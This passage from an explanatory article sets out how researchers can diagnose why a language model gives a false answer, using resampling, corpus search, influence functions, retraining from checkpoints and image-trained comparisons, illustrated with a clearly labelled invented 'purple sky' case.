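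| Cause | Resample and rephrase | Try other tasks | Search the corpus | Change documents and retrain | Compare with a matched model trained on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-induced | "Purple" with some wordings, "blue" with neutral ones | Model uses blue | Plenty of true statements | Little change | Same error with the same wording |
| Missing information | Colours vary between samples | No consistent colour | Few statements, true or false | Adding true statements corrects it | Pictures correct it, but so do informative captions alone |
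| False text | "Purple" with most wordings | Model uses purple | Mostly false statements | Removing false statements reduces "purple"; adding true ones brings back "blue" | Pictures help about as much as equivalent true text |
| Source weighing | Both colours; naming a source shifts the balance | Blue in some tasks, purple in others | Good evidence for blue, plus repeated or unreliable claims of purple | Removing copies corrects it without any new true statements | Pictures help about as much as equivalent true text |
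| Limits of text | Wrong with every wording | Model fails wherever the right colour matters | Plenty of true statements | No added text corrects it | Pictures with matching captions correct it; captions alone don't |

The claim in the last row, that text can't teach a model which colour word is right, goes further than Bender and Koller's argument. An error caused by reporting bias belongs in the row for missing information if a few plain sentences would correct it.

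### Questioning the model

Simhi and colleagues ask a neutral question six times, which is a good start, but more samples are better. Even if "purple" never appears in 100 samples, its true rate could be as high as 3 percent. With an open model, researchers can read the probability of "purple" directly. They should also look at the other answers, because a mixture of green, red and purple suggests that the model is guessing. However, a model that lacks the fact may also keep guessing the same common colour.

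Next, they can give the model tasks that depend on the sky's colour without asking for it, such as choosing paint for the sky in a mural. These tasks can reveal a falsehood that direct questions miss. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. The models then played a game in which they chose cards based on their knowledge of capital cities. Even when a model still answered the direct question about a fact correctly, training on false documents pushed its choices toward the false answer.

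Slocum and colleagues found the opposite in their model, which used a false law of gravity to solve problems but marked the same law as an error in someone else's text. So either false text or poor weighing of sources could make a model treat the sky as blue in one task and purple in another, and questioning the model may not be enough to tell which is the cause.

### Searching the training text

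In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) traced models' errors to training text on a larger scale. They gave 14 models 10,923 prompts in nine areas, including programming, biographies and scientific references. Their software split about 150,000 responses into separate claims and checked each claim, for example against the official index of Python packages. GPT-4 got between 4 and 86 percent of its claims wrong, depending on the area.

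The researchers then searched large text collections for some of these errors and sorted them into three types. An error was Type A if the collections contained the correct fact, Type B if they contained the false claim or a statement that became false when taken out of context, and Type C if they contained neither. An error can be both Type A and Type B.

The results varied by subject. Between 38 and 72 percent of the Python package names that models invented appeared in the corpora, which made them Type B errors. But some of these names were legitimate where they appeared, for example as the name of a file in the writer's own project or a function inside another package. When models named the wrong university for a US senator, the corpus commonly contained the right one, which made the mistake a Type A error. Models also described meetings between people whose lives never overlapped, such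 as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. The two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models had probably not learned these stories from a false account.

The types describe what the corpus contains, which isn't enough to identify the cause. A Type A error could come from the prompt, from poor weighing of sources, or from a fact that appeared too rarely for the model to learn it. The prompt is a likely cause of the errors about meetings, because the researchers asked models to "tell me about the famous meeting", as if it had happened. GPT-4 accepted this premise about 3 times in 1,500, while Mistral 7B did so 1,019 times. Asking Mistral neutrally whether the two people ever met would show how much the wording mattered. The prompt may also have contributed to the errors about senators. The question was whether any senator from a certain state had attended a certain university,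 and the model had to answer yes or no before naming anyone. The right answer was always no, so a model that began with "yes" had to name someone who didn't fit.

Most of these models' developers also hadn't published their training data, so for packages, Ravichander and colleagues searched C4, a public collection of web pages, for the Llama models and OpenWebText for OpenAI's. A match in a substitute corpus may come from a page the model was never trained on. Only OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, had public training data, and it had the smallest share of matches, 28 of 73 packages. The researchers also searched for facts as they appeared in the models' output, so some Type C errors may have had a source that only implied the claim.

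An error about the sky would almost certainly be both Type A and Type B, since any large web corpus is likely to contain both the true claim and the false one. Researchers would need to know how often each claim appears, who makes it, and whether the false statements agree with one another. In Krestnikov's larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, the right answer scored 5 points above the no-preference level when the model couldn't predict the corpus's false answers, and 7 points below it when those answers followed a rule the model could learn.

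A tool called OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) makes it easier to find such text for OLMo models. It searches a model's entire training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. An index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so the program can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The program finds passages of a response that appear word for word in the data and keeps the longest and least common ones. For each passage, it retrieves up to ten documents, then ranks them by how well their words match the conversation. All but the last steps take about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

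OLMoTrace is less useful for an answer like "the sky is purple", because the phrase is short and may appear in thousands of documents, and the tool would show only ten of them at random. Infini-gram, the search engine it is built on, can count every occurrence, but someone would still have to read a sample, since "nobody thinks the sky is purple" contains the same phrase.

Searching for exact words can also miss the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first after someone had renamed the variables in a long piece of code, because the new names broke one long match into short fragments that many documents shared. Similarly, a search for "the sky is purple" would miss "a violet sky stretched over the town".

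### Why a match doesn't prove influence

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the response. A model may have been trained on a page about a purple sky without the page affecting its answer, or it may answer "purple" because of pages that no search for the phrase would find.

Influence functions try to estimate a passage's effect from the model itself:

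$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training passage, $q$ is a question together with the model's answer, and $L$ is the prediction error. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ measures how the error on the passage would change with a small change in each model parameter. $H$ describes how quickly those gradients change, and its inverse corrects for this. The score is high when learning the passage would make the answer more probable.

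*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this method, TrackStar, to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages in its training data. The paper compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by shared words. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact. But when the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages increased the probability of the answer more than 2.5 times as much as BM25's.

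They also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5 percent of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the answer, often because the answer was acceptable after all. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was comedian, but he is both. More often, the passages matched only part of the claim. When the model gave English instead of French as the language of "Présent", one of the top passages was a page that repeated "this entry is only available in English". A model might similarly say "purple" because of pages that repeat the word without mentioning the sky.

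Influence scores are estimates, so Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared them with the results of retraining. They trained small models with and without the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Paris and France. They examined the facts that a model learned only when those sentences were present. For the model trained on Wikipedia, they took the ten sentences with the highest influence scores for each fact. Only 19 percent of these sentences contained both names, while 66 percent contained just one. Some of the sentences with one name may still have affected the answer, since training a model on many sentences containing "Paris" makes it more likely to output that word.

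### Changing the text and training again

The most direct way to test whether documents caused an error is to train the model without them. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. Researchers choose the answers they want to explain, find training documents that may have contributed, and remove or edit them. They then repeat part of the training from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model, and compare the result with the original. A difference shows that the documents had an effect, though they may not be the only cause.

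Restarting training from a checkpoint takes much less compute than starting over, but it doesn't undo what the model learned before the checkpoint. If the model had already read 1,000 pages about a purple sky by then, removing 1,000 later ones may change little.

A model can also retain a fact after the obvious passages are removed from its training data. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia model, removing them reduced accuracy on 3,221 facts only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found that a model could still predict many facts after every sentence containing both the subject and the answer was removed. Removing text about the subject more broadly worked better. Removing a similar amount of text while keeping the factual evidence left accuracy almost unchanged, so the smaller corpus doesn't explain the drop.

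Finetuning the model on extra documents is easier, but it only shows what can change the model's answer. If 1,000 new pages about a purple sky make the model say "purple", such pages can cause the error, but they may not have caused it originally. Adding true statements is more informative. If they correct the error, the limits of text can't explain it, though the original cause could still be missing information, false text or poor weighing of sources.

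### Comparing with a model trained on images

This comparison needs matched pairs of models like those Yang and colleagues used. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, found three open families with such pairs: Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's Pixtral with its text-only partner, and LLaVA.

In one test, Qwen and Pixtral models had to count rectangles and trapeziums in a drawing. They did well when they saw the picture. When they received only the computer code that would draw it, they did much worse, about as well as their text-only counterparts. Image training could therefore leave a model's written answer about the sky unchanged, even if the training pictures showed the right colour.

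Image training can also make a model worse at answering written questions. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) mentions a vision-language model, Molmo, that did worse than its text-only base on tests such as MMLU. A fair comparison therefore needs the original text-only model, a copy trained on captions alone, and a copy trained on mismatched image-caption pairs.

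### Twelve purple skies in 100

The following case and its results are invented. An open base model continues "On a clear day at noon, the sky is" with "blue" in 86 of 100 samples, "purple" in 12 and "grey" in 2. Given the sample size, the true rate of "purple" is probably between 7 and 20 percent. A novel could begin with the prompt's words, so the best initial guess is a prompt-induced error.

The researchers try six plain wordings, some preceded by ordinary questions with correct answers. In this invented result, each wording produces "purple" 10 to 14 times in 100. The prompt is therefore a poor explanation for the error, and missing information is unlikely because the model answers "blue" so often. When the researchers begin with "According to the weather service", "purple" appears only once in 100 samples. The model seems to associate the two colours with different sources, so the best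 guess is now that it weighs sources poorly. If the plain wordings had never produced "purple", the researchers could have concluded that the prompt caused the error.

The next step is to write other tasks as unfinished documents for the base model to continue. In an invented example, the model writes "blue" in 99 of 100 physics lessons about the midday sky, but writes "purple" in 11 of 100 paint orders for a mural of that sky. The error isn't confined to one sentence, and the model has also learned that the sky is blue. Either false training text or poor weighing of sources could explain this result.

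The invented corpus search finds 40,000 passages that call the clear midday sky blue and 6,000 that call it purple. The researchers read some of the purple passages and discover that 5,900 are copies of one joke page. The corpus contained ample evidence for blue, so poor source weighing is again a better explanation than a simple false-text error, even though the false passages make up 13 percent of the total, close to the model's 12 percent.

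To test this, the researchers retrain the model from a checkpoint saved before it was trained on any of the copies. They read the probability of "purple" directly instead of sampling, because telling 12 percent from 6 percent would take about 350 samples from each version. They also train each version several times, since random differences between training runs can affect the result.

| Training text | Probability of "purple" (invented) |
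|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12% |
| All 5,900 copies of the joke page removed | 1% |
| All but one copy removed | 1% |
| 5,900 unrelated passages removed | 12% |
| 5,900 new true statements about the sky added | 11% |

The copies caused nearly all of the error, and a single copy did almost no harm, so the problem was the weight the model gave to repetition. Adding true statements hardly helped because the 6,000 false passages still made up about 12 percent of the larger total. A developer who assumed the model lacked information would have added thousands of accurate passages for almost no benefit.

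If removing the copies had left the probability at 12 percent, the joke page would no longer be a good explanation. The researchers could then use influence scores to choose other passages to remove, including some that mention purple but not the sky.

Finally, they train the original model on captioned photographs and, separately, on the captions alone. In the invented result, the probability of "purple" falls to 6 percent in both cases, so the captions are enough to explain the improvement. Removing the copies had already corrected the error without any pictures, which made the limits of text an unlikely explanation.

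### Where the procedure fails

If the training corpus is not public, outsiders can complete only the first two tests. These may show that the prompt caused the error, but in the hypothetical case they would not have ruled out either false text or poor weighing of sources. An outsider could find the joke page by searching the public web, but could not learn how many copies of it the developers had kept.

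Causes can also combine. Removing one copy of the joke page would have changed almost nothing, although the copies together caused nearly all of the error. Sindlinger and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of methods that estimate the effect of removing one training example at a time. A prompt can add to the effect of false text too. If mentioning dusk raised the probability of "purple" from 12 to 30 percent, researchers would need to test both wordings with and without the copies in the training data to find how much the wording and the copies each contributed.

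Post-training can hide a base model's error. An assistant built on the hypothetical model might always answer "blue" when asked but still order purple paint, much as Tian and Rizoiu's models answered correctly but made choices that reflected false documents. Post-training can also introduce new errors. Comparing the assistant with its base model helps show whether an error came from the base model or from post-training, but only if the developers have released both.

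The image comparison has a similar problem. The pairs Singh and colleagues identified are all open models, and no matched text-only versions of the leading closed models seem to be public. Results from the open pairs may not apply to much larger systems.

Some errors may fit none of the five causes. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 false statements in summaries by the better models and found that 83 came from misreading the text being summarised. In those cases, the correct information was in the prompt, and the false statement didn't have to come from the training data.
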